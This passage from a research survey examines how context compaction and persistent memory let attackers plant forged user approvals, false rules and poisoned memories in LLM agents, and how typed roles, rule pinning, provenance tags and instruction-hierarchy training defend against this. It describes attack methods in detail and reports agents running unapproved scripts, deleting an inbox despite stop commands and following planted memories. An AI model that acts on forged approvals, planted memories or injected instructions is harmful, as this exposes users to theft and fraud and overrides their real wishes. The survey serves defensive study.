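The harness typically keeps the full history on disk, so it could in principle write each new summary from the original. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) explains that products don't do this because of the cost and delay. Summarizing 800,000 tokens of history into 100,000 with Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes, and the harness would have to do it for every question the user asked.

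A summary can lose a great deal even when the summarizer knows what the reader will need. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's compaction service a list of 15,000 items and told it that later questions would only ask whether an item was on the list. Afterward, the model answered little better than chance. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for such questions, made far fewer errors in the same amount of space. Storing such a list doesn't require a language model, but a control experiment traced the errors to compaction rather than to the model's other mistakes.

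### How a stranger's approval becomes the user's

Dabirsiaghi (2026), in *Compaction Laundering*, studied what happens to role labels when a harness prepares the history for the summarizer. During normal operation, each message has a typed role, stored in a separate field that the message's author can't change. Some harnesses pass these fields on to the summarizer. Others flatten the history into one long string and put a plain-text label before each message to show who wrote it.

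The flattening harnesses did not check whether a web page or file already contained text that looked like one of these labels. If it did, the string appeared to contain a new message from the user. The summarizer could not distinguish this message from a real one, so it recorded the contents as what the user wanted.

Dabirsiaghi, of the security company Pixee, planted the same forged message in histories from nine coding harnesses. The message claimed that the user had already approved a setup command. Three models summarized each history five times using the harness's own code and prompt, and a language model judged whether each summary attributed the approval to the user.

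| Harness | What the summarizer received | Forged approvals recorded as the user's |
|---|---|---|
| pi, OpenCode, Aider | Flattened text | 15 of 15 each |
| OpenHands | Flattened text | 14 of 15 |
| Cline | Flattened text | 13 of 15 |
| Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Continue | Typed roles | 0 of 15 each |

The forged text often survived in the typed harnesses' summaries too, but it appeared there as a document's claim. In a related test on pi, summaries attributed the approval to the user 87% of the time when the planted text carried the false label and 6% of the time when the same words had no label.

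Typed roles worked every time, which is a little surprising because earlier sections described models that judge a speaker by style even when the role label is correct. All nine harnesses received the same planted text, which relied on flattening to make its label look real. Text written to confuse a summarizer that sees typed roles might sometimes succeed.

Warning the summarizer about injections was a weak substitute, because a summarizer can detect a suspicious command and still attribute it to the wrong source. Dabirsiaghi tested the warning from Gemini CLI's summary prompt on flattened histories. The share of attacks attributed to the user fell from 83 to 62% on an OpenAI model and from 86 to 60% on a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, but only from 53 to 46% on an Anthropic model.

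Later compactions did not clear up the error. Over five rounds, the judge's verdict stayed the same in 52 of 54 sequences.

### From a false record to an action

A false approval in the summary does harm only if the agent acts on it. Dabirsiaghi gave summaries from pi to an agent that could run commands and counted how often it ran the command the user had supposedly approved. The agent ran it in 5 of 5 runs with about 26,000 tokens of history, but in 2 of 5 with 112,000 or 263,000 tokens, although the false approval was in the summary every time. In longer sessions the approval was one line among many, and the agent more often investigated before acting.

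In the long sessions, the agent was more careful about a risky command, whoever seemed to have approved it, but it was no better at spotting forgeries. When the approval really had come from the user, the agent also ran the command in 5 of 5 short sessions and 2 of 5 long ones.

The agent ran the command in 1 of 5 long sessions with OpenCode, Cline and Aider, which are also flattening harnesses. It did so in 4 of 5 with OpenHands, which truncates each event and so gave the summarizer a much smaller history. The rate in full windows is therefore roughly 20 to 40%. These samples are very small, and 2 successes in 5 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 5 to 85%. The test agent also had no permission checks, whereas Codex blocks network access by default, which would stop a command that downloads something.

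Dabirsiaghi also ran the whole attack on the real pi program, with a scripted user, an ordinary coding task and a setup guide on an attacker's web server. Each session was paired with a clean one, in which the guide was the same except that it lacked the forged line. At first, the agent usually read the setup script, noted its risks and declined to run it. After compaction, the user asked it to carry on, and it ran the script in 3 of 6 sessions with the forged line and 0 of 5 clean sessions. Dabirsiaghi excluded a sixth clean session because the agent had already run the script before compaction.

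A split of three in six against none in five would happen by chance about one time in eight if the forged line had no effect, so the live test can't establish the rate by itself. The session logs are stronger evidence about the mechanism. In one log, the summary kept the agent's warnings about the script and added that the user had now approved running it. The only record of where the approval came from was the original tool result, which the model could no longer see. The agent ran the script two seconds after the user's next message.

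The agent's earlier caution could also protect it if the summary preserved the conclusion. In a separate experiment, the history included a thorough security review that ended in a refusal, and the agent ran the command in only 1 of 40 sessions with forged text. Some of those forgeries claimed that the agent had checked the script and found it safe. The summarizer could check such claims against the recorded tool results, and sometimes rejected them, but it had nothing to check claims about the user's wishes against. In live tests with a command that would have stolen credentials, the agent never ran the command, even when the summary contained the approval.

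Attackers can also plant false prohibitions. Dabirsiaghi planted a rule against touching one folder and then gave a new agent a task that required editing a file there. The agent's plan avoided the file 92% of the time, compared with 98% when the user had set the rule and 6% when there was no rule. An attacker could use this method to steer an agent that reviews code for security problems away from the one file that contains a backdoor.

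### Repairing the record

Keeping typed roles is the most reliable fix, and four of the nine harnesses already do it. Dabirsiaghi also recommends escaping anything in a tool result that looks like a role label before the harness flattens the history, which would be a small change to ordinary code.

The effect of escaping is uncertain. Dabirsiaghi predicts that escaped text would behave like text with no label, but tested only removing the label. A language model reads the flattened history, and escaping did little to stop the forged records in Choi and colleagues' work. Escaping may help more here, since a role label is simpler than a data record, but this still needs to be tested.

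The harness can also check the finished summary by comparing every statement attributed to the user with the user's real messages, which it still has in memory. Requiring an exact match rejected 72 to 100% of legitimate statements because good summaries paraphrase. Dabirsiaghi's working version checks whether a statement resembles the untrusted text more closely than anything the user wrote. If so, the harness keeps the statement but marks its author as unknown.

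This check caught 77% of the forged approvals and wrongly flagged 2% of legitimate statements, though the 2% figure comes from only four clean sessions. Dabirsiaghi did not test attacks designed to get around the check, and an attacker who imitated the user's phrasing would probably succeed more often. Dabirsiaghi has reported the flaw to all five affected projects.

### Rules that vanish from the summary

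Compaction can do damage with no attacker involved. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, connected OpenClaw to her email account and told it to confirm before acting. Fortune (2026) quotes her describing "watching it speedrun deleting your inbox". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* adds that the agent continued despite repeated commands to stop. Yue explains in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* that the setup had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost the original instruction.

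That is Yue's own diagnosis, and Yue also mentioned deleting some instructions to be proactive and possibly missing others. But *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) reproduced the failure in an experiment. An agent told to suggest emails for deletion and wait for permission did so before compaction, but deleted emails without approval afterward. On one of the paper's test sets, at most 28.6% of such side conditions survived compaction.

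In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) measured how losing a rule affects an agent's behavior. In each session, the agent received a rule, did some routine work and then got a request that the rule forbade. A program checked whether the agent's tool call broke the rule. Chen ran nine tasks three times each on seven models under seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 sessions. For three of those conditions, the table shows the share of sessions in which the agent broke the rule.

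| Model | No rule given | Rule in full view | After compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| All seven | 47% | 0% | 30% |

Across 405 compacted sessions with five of the models, including some sessions with planted attacks, the agent never broke the rule when the summary preserved it and broke it 38% of the time when the summary left it out. Chen then edited a summary by hand for GLM-5.1. The model broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary omitted it and never when the rule was restored.

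How well an agent follows its rules after compaction depends heavily on which model writes the summary. On the tasks where compaction did the most damage, GLM-5.1 broke the rule 7% of the time when it worked from its own summaries and 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. A developer who uses another model for summaries to save money may therefore change how well the agent follows its rules.

### Company rules and safety norms

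Five of Chen's tasks used organizational rules, such as a ban on emailing outsiders or a $100 spending limit. The other four used safety norms, such as not revealing a customer's Social Security number. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for the organizational rules and by only 6 for the safety norms.

Models learn in training to refuse requests that are dangerous almost anywhere, so they still refuse many of them after the written rule is gone. But emailing an outside lawyer is normally helpful, and a model can't learn from training that one particular company forbids it. The same is true of the email assistant's rule about paying only suppliers in the address book. A safety test of plainly dangerous requests would therefore miss most of the problem.

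The effect of compaction also depends on where the rule sits in the context. Compaction caused no extra violations when Chen put organizational rules in the system message, which the harness did not summarize. It raised violations by 50 points when the rule came from the user, 45 when it came from a memory entry, and 33 when it came from a tool result.

An attacker can also plant text that asks the summarizer to leave a rule out. Chen's standard version of this attack did not raise the violation rate overall (28%, compared with 30% after ordinary compaction), though it raised GLM-5.1's rate from 0 to 22%. After trying several wordings on three models, Chen reached violation rates of 65 to 100% on the organizational rules. A planted document that made no such request produced rates of 40 to 85%, so much of the effect came from the amount of text added.

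### Pinning the rules in place

In Chen's remedy, constraint pinning, the harness stores the rules separately and inserts them word for word after every compaction. Violations fell to zero on all seven models, with and without the standard attacks. The pinned rule took up about 47 tokens, and agents still completed 99% of the permitted actions in a separate test.

Pinning guarantees that the rule stays in the model's input, but the model can still treat the rule as canceled. When Chen added a forged notice from the operator to the recent messages, agents broke pinned rules 17% of the time. Stating that nothing in the conversation could override the rule lowered the rate to 10%. Chen concludes that real updates need a channel outside the model's input text, because an attacker can imitate anything in that text.

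*Ghost in the Context* (2026) makes a related proposal that the harness reserve part of the context window for rules, which otherwise compete with untrusted content for the same limited space. A long document could then never change which rules the model sees. If the rules themselves don't fit, the harness should stop instead of continuing with some missing.

### Good scores and lost instructions

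Chen deliberately made the summaries very short, which affects how far the 30% figure applies elsewhere. With a 300-word limit, 88% of rules survived and agents violated 7%. With a 15-word limit, 23% survived and agents violated 28%. Real products usually allow longer summaries.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested compaction on tasks that take hours, such as reproducing a research paper or rebuilding a program from scratch. They used OpenCode and varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same at every threshold, even though GPT-5.4 went through many compactions per run at the lowest one. But GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller context window, scored only 0.38 on the research-paper tasks at the lowest threshold, compared with about 0.60 from 260,000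 tokens upward.

The scores do not show which rules the summaries lost. The program-building task had three rules against cheating: no copying the original, no internet access and no disguising the original as new work. On average, about one of the three was missing after the first summary and about two by the tenth, even though the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. Models differed widely, with an average of 0.51 rules missing from Claude Opus 4.6's summaries and 2.73 from GPT-5.3-Codex's.

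Salle and colleagues then looked at 44 real coding sessions between people and Claude Code. They used language models to extract 269 instructions that users had given before a compaction and to check which ones reached the summary. The summaries omitted 19% of the instructions overall, but only 6% of those about what to build, compared with 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

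The researchers' explanation is that an agent can recover the purpose of a half-built program by reading the program's files, but an instruction not to touch a folder may exist only in the conversation. Most benchmarks measure the finished product, so an agent can lose half its instructions about conduct and still get full marks. However, the study doesn't show how often losing these instructions leads to bad behavior. On the program-building task, agents that cheated began doing so before the first compaction, so the missing rules can't have caused the cheating.

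Summaries lose many real rules but reliably keep forged approvals. OpenCode appears in both studies, with forged approvals surviving in 15 of 15 summaries in one and real rules steadily disappearing in the other. One likely reason is that the forged approval concerned a step the agent still had to take, so a summary written to help the agent continue would include it, while a ban on internet access doesn't help the agent continue. If that is right, compaction preserves permissions better than prohibitions, which is the opposite of what safety requires, but nobody has yet compared the two directly.

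### Losing track of what has been done

Compaction can also leave an agent unsure of what it has already finished. Min and colleagues studied this in AppWorld, a set of simulated phone and computer apps in which the agent can look up almost any fact again. At each of 590 compactions, they restored the state of the task several times and let the agent continue from either the full recent history or a summary of it. When it continued from the summary, the agent made more calls that the apps rejected, starting with its first action, and more often repeated calls it had already made.

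The agent also had more trouble recognizing the end of a task when it worked from a summary. When a run had been about to finish, the agent stopped in 67% of samples if it could see the whole history, but in only 45% if it had a summary under a limit of 2,000 tokens. Most products use a far larger limit, and all these runs used one model, MiniMax-M3.

At limits of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, keeping only the latest messages worked about as well as summarizing, since the agent could see exactly what it had just done. But it was the worst at preserving rules of the four methods Chen tested, with violations at 38%, because users tend to state their rules at the start. An email assistant that kept only recent messages might still have the record of paying an invoice but lose the instruction to get permission before paying the next one.

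## Stored plans and memories that return to the context

Between sessions, an email assistant keeps only what it has saved to persistent memory. Coding agents often keep notes in text files, other assistants use a searchable database, and some web agents store a plan for the current task and reread it before each step. Unlike a compaction summary, a saved note can re-enter the context weeks later, during a different job.

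### How a note loses its source

Suppose that in March the email assistant reads a message giving a new bank account for the supplier and saves a note with the number. In April the office manager asks it to pay an invoice. The harness searches the notes for the supplier's name and adds the March note to the context, and the assistant pays. By then the context no longer contains the email, only the note, which is in the assistant's own words.

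Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, describe this cycle with two equations. Let M be the stored memories and U everything the assistant reads in the first session, including documents. W is the step that writes memories, R the step that retrieves them and G the model's production of a response. Then

M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

where U′ is the request in the later session and y is the response. An attacker who controls a document controls part of U and needs no access to M or U′. The original document U doesn't appear in the second equation, so it affects the response only through what W kept. If W kept the account number and dropped the sender, the model can't work out from the note who supplied the number.

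Agents easily drop the source of information when they write notes because they summarize, as they do in compaction. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) calls this laundering. Retrieval doesn't restore the source. According to *The Price of Safety* (2026), it ranks memories by similarity to the current request and never checks whether they can be trusted.

For a false memory to do harm, the agent has to save it, retrieve it and act on it:

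P(harm) = P(saved) × P(retrieved, if saved) × P(acted on, if retrieved)

Researchers often measure only part of this product. Some plant the false note themselves, which sets the first factor to 1. Their results show how an agent treats a note already in its store, but not whether an outsider could have put it there. Others send the agent a document or an email and check what it saves.

### False plans in web agents

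In *Context manipulation attacks* (2025), Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues planted false steps in the stored context of two open-source web agents, an attack they call plan injection. Browser-use chooses one step at a time based on the user's goal and the record of what it has done. Agent-E writes a plan first, has a separate component carry it out and reviews its progress after every step.

The attacker in these experiments could write to the agent's stored context but could not change the user's request, the web pages or the agent's code. The researchers argue that this access is realistic when an agent keeps its context on the user's device or with an outside storage service. But an attacker with that access has already broken into part of the system, and the experiments measure only what happens after that.

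In 45 web tasks, the attacker tried to make the agent send the user's name, address and date of birth to an outside site. Without defenses, false plans and ordinary injections in web pages both succeeded more than 80% of the time. The researchers then added safety guidelines to the system prompt and tagged web content, but not the plan, as data. Attacks from web pages became much less effective, but false plans still succeeded 46% of the time on Agent-E and 63% on Browser-use.

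According to the paper's abstract, plan injection succeeds up to three times as often as comparable prompt attacks. In the list of contributions, the same figure describes a different comparison, between false plans connected to the user's task and unconnected ones. The Browser-use results fit the second comparison, with success rates of 63% for the best-connected plans and 19% for unconnected ones.

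In a separate test on Agent-E, none of the attempts to steal private data worked when the false steps were unrelated to the user's request, because the planner compared the steps with the request and rejected them. Steps on the same topic worked 35.6% of the time, and the rate rose to 53.3% when the researchers also gave the agent an apparent reason to need the private data. An attacker who knows the user's task can write steps that seem to fit it, which makes the planner less likely to reject them.

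The kind of question mattered even more. False plans on the same topic changed the agent's answer to 94.7% of opinion questions but only 18.7% of factual ones. A false fact can conflict with what the agent finds online or already knows, but an opinion, such as which product is most influential, is less likely to. These agents ran on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, so the rates are dated.

### One memory for every user

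In *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (2025), an overlapping team, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, studied ElizaOS, a framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency and talk to people on social media. They found that ElizaOS kept all its conversation history in one database and used it for every user and platform. They sent an agent a Discord message that contained an invented record of an earlier exchange and ended with a harmless question. The agent answered the question, and ElizaOS stored the entire message. When a different user later asked on X for a transfer, the agent sent the money to the attacker's address. The experiment used a test network and no real funds.

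An attacker could add text to this store without persuading the agent, because the software saved whatever anyone wrote. To measure how agents act on false memories, the researchers built CrAIBench, a benchmark of 166 cryptocurrency tasks. They placed the same core text either in a tool result or in a list of the agent's past plans. On the strongest of four models, the text almost never worked in the tool result but worked 55.1% of the time in the list of past plans. Position seems to account for the difference, since the tool-result version had extra persuasive wording around it, while the version in the list was introduced by a neutral phrase.

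The four models were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, all from 2024 or early 2025. Newer models may be less likely to accept their memories as accurate.

Extra training cut the success rate of memory attacks on a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-14B, from 85.1% to 1.7% on CrAIBench's single-step tasks. The model also completed slightly more of its ordinary tasks. The researchers trained it on cryptocurrency requests with planted memories, much like the ones in the test, so the result may not carry over to other kinds of false memory.

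### Two studies that seem to disagree

Two papers from July 2026 appear to reach opposite conclusions about whether outsiders can alter an agent's memory. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) found it difficult to make Claude Code and Codex overwrite their own memory files by showing them outside content. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduced MemGhost, a single-email attack that succeeded in 87.5% of cases on OpenClaw and 71.4% on an agent built with Claude Code's software kit.

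Gadgil and colleagues base their finding on some early attempts, for which they give no success rate. They then set aside the question of how false entries get in and planted them themselves in the files of a fictional software engineer. One entry told the agent to add code that would expose the engineer's private key. Another told it to install an old version of a package with known security flaws, and a third told it to recommend a particular credit card. The table shows how often the agent complied, out of ten trials each.

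| Model | Expose the key | Install the old package | Recommend the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% |

Each entry was in a different file, so the columns don't show which goal is easiest for an attacker. With ten trials, a score of zero is consistent with a true rate as high as 26%. Still, agents often acted on what they found in their files, especially when it looked like routine work. Opus 4.7, for example, installed the flawed package nine times but never exposed the key.

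GPT-5.2's compliance rate of zero for the package is misleading, because the model accepted the instruction, moved it into the most trusted file in the workspace and told the user to run the installation. Compliance rates also don't measure what happens to an entry after an agent refuses it. When Gadgil and colleagues ran several sessions in a row, Opus 4.7 refused to expose the key every time but never removed the entry from the file. It recognized the credit card rule as a probable injection, but usually only suggested that the user delete it, and the rule survived in nine of ten sequences. A weaker model that opened the same files later would still find the rule.

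An agent's own work can make a planted entry more convincing. Haiku 4.5 exposed the key in six of ten first sessions and all ten later ones. The researchers attribute the increase to harmful code that the first session left in the project, where it looked like established practice.

Zhang and colleagues put one malicious email among ordinary ones in an inbox, let the agent process the mail, and asked a related question in a new session. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent saved the false memory, did not reveal it to the user, and later acted on it. Both headline figures come from background mode, in which the agent checks the mail on a schedule without a user's request. The table also shows the results when a user asked for a summary of the mail, and when the user also asked the agent to report what it had done.

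| Agent and model | Handwritten attacks | MemGhost, background | MemGhost, user asks for a summary | MemGhost, user also asks for a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | 0% | 87.5% | 75.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Code kit, Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 71.4% | 48.2% | 23.2% |

The first column probably explains much of the disagreement. Five kinds of handwritten attack failed completely on these two agents. For MemGhost, the researchers trained a language model to write the emails, using an imitation agent for practice. If Gadgil and colleagues tried only simple attacks, we would expect those attacks to fail, given the other study's results.

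The two groups also defined success differently. Zhang and colleagues counted the first step as successful if the false memory reached any part of the agent's lasting records in a usable form. Gadgil and colleagues were trying to change the files that hold an agent's standing rules, which they suspect agents treat as privileged. An agent might save a fact from an email but still refuse to rewrite its instructions.

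The groups had no model in common, and models vary widely in how vulnerable they are. The plainest handwritten email succeeded 78.6% of the time on Grok 4.1 Fast and 25.0% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in background mode, but never on Sonnet 4.6. The choice of model can't explain everything, though. GPT-5.5, one of the models in *Bad Memory*, saved false memories in up to 99.8% of cases when Pulipaka and colleagues gave it documents with text they had refined through automated search. Their tests used memories about the user, which an assistant is supposed to collect.

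That refined text was much less effective against Claude Sonnet 4.6, which saved the false memory in 15 of 200 cases (7.5%) involving an agent's actions. The MemGhost emails led the same model to save a false memory 73.2% of the time in background mode. The settings differ, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable, but a model that resists one optimized attack can evidently still be vulnerable to another.

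The headline figures also depend on how Zhang and colleagues chose their cases. They wrote 200 false memories, planted each directly in OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and kept the 108 that changed the agent's behavior. This makes sense for studying how false memories get in, but it excludes memories the agent would have ignored. If the 92 discarded memories had gotten in just as easily but never changed the agent's behavior, the success rate on that agent would have been about 47% (0.875 × 108/200).

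Pulipaka and colleagues found that, depending on the model, 60 to 89% of the false memories that reached the context led to the action the attacker intended. They planted the same number of false memories for each model so that they could fairly test how even models that rarely save such memories respond to them.

When users asked what the agent had done, the condition in the last column of the MemGhost table, OpenClaw still saved the false memory in 67.9% of cases. The attack counted as a failure because the agent's reply usually revealed it, but a user who skimmed the reply would still have the false memory in the store.

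### Attempts by real companies

Microsoft (2026) reported that companies were trying to promote their products by adding instructions to the memories of people's AI assistants, a practice it named "AI Recommendation Poisoning". Its researchers examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies, in industries including finance, health and legal services. Many of the links were behind buttons offering to summarize a page with AI. Clicking one opened the person's assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source.

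All 31 were real businesses, including one security vendor. Microsoft traced the technique to free tools marketed as a way to get a site noticed by AI.

This is good evidence that companies are trying to influence what assistants remember, but much weaker evidence that they succeed. Microsoft does not say how many people clicked or how many assistants saved the text, and it gives no case in which a recommendation changed. It illustrates the effect with a made-up website and a hypothetical finance chief. It also says that results varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behavior reported earlier.

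The method also differs from placing text in an email that the assistant reads, because the company's text reaches the assistant as the user's own message. A harness that accurately recorded the source of each memory would therefore record the user as the source.

### Screening and ranking memories

A developer can try to stop false memories when the agent saves them, retrieves them or is about to act on them. Screening memories as they are saved works badly against plain falsehoods. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested a memory product made by his own company. The product's filter caught 83.2% of indirect prompt injections in a separate test, but it refused none of 360 false memories that stated wrong facts, such as how many playlists a user had. These made up 1.2% of the stored memories, yet the share of questions the system answered correctly fell from 85% to 30%. Like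 the false claims of permission that Meta's classifiers could not detect, the false memories contained no injection pattern.

The product also ranked memories partly by the channel they came through. In simplified form, a memory's score was

score = a × similarity + b × trust

so a false memory from an untrusted channel beats a true one from a trusted channel when its advantage in similarity, multiplied by a, is larger than its disadvantage in trust, multiplied by b. With the settings the company had shipped, a similarity advantage of 0.175 was enough. The false memories had an advantage of 0.32 because their wording resembled the questions, and the ranking made no measurable difference.

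Raising b helped as long as the trusted memories contained the answers. In one test where most of the untrusted material was harmless, accuracy rose from 32% to 70%. When the answers had arrived through untrusted channels, the system retrieved none of the memories it needed for the 120 questions, and accuracy fell to 4%. Karunanidhi concludes that no setting of b would work for this kind of score. He suggests limiting how much of the retrieved material can be untrusted instead of penalizing each item, but has not built such a system.

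Estimating trust from a memory's text doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker can write confidently. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) reports better resistance when a memory's trust score is the lower of two values, one for its source and one for its content. Confident writing then can't raise the score above the source's value.

### Provenance tags and what they cost

All these methods need a reliable record of the source. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* proposes setting a memory's authority when the agent first saves it, based on the content's source, so that later summaries can't raise it. The note about the supplier's bank account would keep a tag identifying the email it came from, however often the assistant rewrote the note.

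Motwani (2026), in *Ask, Forget, Repair*, tested such tags in a setting close to the invoice example. Six current models worked through 60 sessions of simulated office work, which included paying suppliers whose bank details sometimes arrived by email. Each model encountered 150 planted items. The models worked with no tags, with visible tags, and with visible tags that the harness also enforced, so that an untrusted memory could not trigger an action unless the user confirmed it.

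| Model | Planted items saved | Acted on, no tags | Acted on, visible tags | Acted on, enforced tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 53% | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 45% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 43% | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 25% | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6% | 2% | 1% | 0% |

Without tags, the models differed mostly in what they chose to save. Once a false item was in the store, they usually acted on it. Haiku 5.5's rate was low because it saved very little, but it also left out genuine information. It saved only three of eight genuine bank accounts that arrived in outside documents, and GPT-6 Luna saved none.

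Visible tags nearly solved the problem for four models, but GPT-6.1 Terra and Llama 4 Maverick often used an untrusted memory when no trusted one was available. In all 990 cases where a model had both a trusted and an untrusted entry and used one of them, it used the trusted one. The tags failed mainly when the user had never supplied the information, which is also when an assistant most needs what it has read.

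With no attacker present, enforcement lowered the share of requests that agents completed correctly without involving the user from between 89% and 100% to 86% on every model. Most of the drop came from agents asking the user about genuine facts from outside. Visible tags without enforcement lowered the share more on some models, with Gemini 3.8 Flash falling from 100% to 70%. In that version, the harness merged entries on the same topic and gave the merged entry the trust level of its least trusted part. A fact the user had confirmed could therefore become untrusted again, requiring the agent to ask again.

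Motwani's attacks were fixed templates that did not adapt to the defense. MemGhost shows that a model can resist simple attacks and still be vulnerable to stronger ones. The results for visible tags may not hold against a better-written email, because they depend on the model's judgment. The enforced rule should hold up better, because the harness applies it no matter how persuasive the text is.

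### Expiry and review

Some designs let memories expire. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), each entry has a trust score that falls with age, and the agent stops using entries whose score drops too low. Expiry limits how long a false memory can do damage, but a new false memory starts with its full score, and a true entry, such as a supplier's account number, loses trust with age even if it is still correct. Motwani found that expiry removed genuine facts along with planted ones. Expiry had no effect when it applied only to text copied word for word from tools, because the notes the models had written themselves remained.

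People can review what an agent stores. Gadgil and colleagues recommend explicit review of changes to the files that hold an agent's rules, and a lower tier of files that can supply facts but can't override those rules. Microsoft advises people to look through their assistant's saved memories, delete any they don't recognize, and clear the memory from time to time if they have clicked questionable links. Tags help here too. If someone discovers that an email was fraudulent, the harness can use the tags to remove everything that came from it, so the person doesn't have to recognize a false account number by sight.

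People also approve things they shouldn't. Motwani's simulated user wrongly approved one in ten confirmation requests for planted values, and these approvals account for all the successful attacks on Llama 4 Maverick under enforcement. When the user approved half of the requests, the attack success rate rose from 5% to 15%. The harness saves each confirmed value as the user's own statement, so if the office manager approves the thief's account number once, the assistant can use it for the next invoice without asking.

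## Training models to tell instructions from observations

A harness can correctly label every email and saved note, but the labels protect the user only if the model acts on them. Ordinary training gives models a weak tendency to do so, and researchers have tried to strengthen it since 2024. Some train models on conflicts between roles or on simulated injections in a marked part of the input, while others change how a model represents outside text.

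### An order of priority

In 2024 Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the instruction hierarchy, which ranks system messages above user messages and user messages above tool results. OpenAI later added a developer role between system and user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, write the policy as a rule for narrowing down responses. Let B₀ be every possible response and Cᵢ the responses that the instructions of the i-th role allow, counting from the top. Then

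Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that leaves at least one response, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if it leaves none

The developer's rule about approved suppliers limits how the email assistant can respond, and the manager's request to pay an invoice limits it further. If an email then tells the assistant to pay a stranger, no response can follow all three instructions, so the assistant ignores the one in the email.

Read literally, the rule allows any order that doesn't conflict with another instruction, such as an emailed request for last month's invoices when nobody has forbidden sending them. According to *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026), Wallace and colleagues addressed this by training models to ignore lower-priority requests that are unrelated to the higher-priority task, as well as those that conflict with it. The model still has to judge which requests are unrelated.

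Guo and colleagues, also at OpenAI, wanted training that a model could not pass by taking shortcuts. A model that refuses whenever it sees a password will protect every password, but it will also refuse to repeat one that isn't secret. They therefore used very easy tasks, such as including a certain word or keeping a PIN private, and had a short program check each response. During training, a second model wrote lower-priority messages meant to make the first model break its rule, tested them on the first model's current version and revised them. Other tasks contained harmless requests that looked forbidden, and the model failed if it refused them. Without these tasks, the trained model scored 0.61 instead of 0.77 for helpfulness on safety-related conversations.

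The training raised GPT-5-Mini's average robustness across 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. The model went from resisting 44% of OpenAI's internal set of injections against agents to resisting 100%, but on a public test, CyberSecEval 2, it improved only from 88% to 91%. Its science and mathematics scores held steady. In ordinary chat, its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%, and a measure of how well users would like its style fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

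The perfect score came from a fixed set of attacks. Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the models, and these attackers could revise their attempts. They shared a bounty, usually $510, for each combination of model and task type. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks with the original model, 11.7% with the trained one, and 7.1% when another copy of the trained model checked each response. The model had trained on the same kinds of tasks, so these results don't show how it would do as an agent reading hostile email. The researchers also trained a model to attack the finished GPT-5-Mini, and the attacker's success rate rose as it trained.

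Other recent work focuses on conflicts between system and user instructions. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) trains models to reason about how the two sets of instructions relate before they answer. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* takes two instructions for processing the same text, runs a program for each, and uses the outputs as examples of a right and a wrong response. Indirect injections arrive in tool results, which rank lower in the hierarchy, so better handling of system-user conflicts is only indirect evidence of how well a model resists them.

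### Marked inputs and simulated attacks

*StruQ* (2024) builds on the separation of prompt and data that Willison had wanted in 2022. A program puts the two into separate parts of a "structured query" before they reach the model, and fine-tuning teaches the model to answer the prompt and ignore instructions in the data. The training examples contain simulated injections, paired with correct answers to the original prompt. *StruQ* reported security against a wide range of human-written injections and some improvement against attacks found by automated optimization.

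Its successor, SecAlign, also shows the model what to avoid. For each attacked input x, the training data includes a response y⁺ that does the user's task and a response y⁻ that obeys the injection. A method called direct preference optimization then minimizes

−log σ( β [ log π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x) ] )

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the model it started as, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant. The quantity falls as the good response becomes more likely, relative to the starting model, and the bad one less likely.

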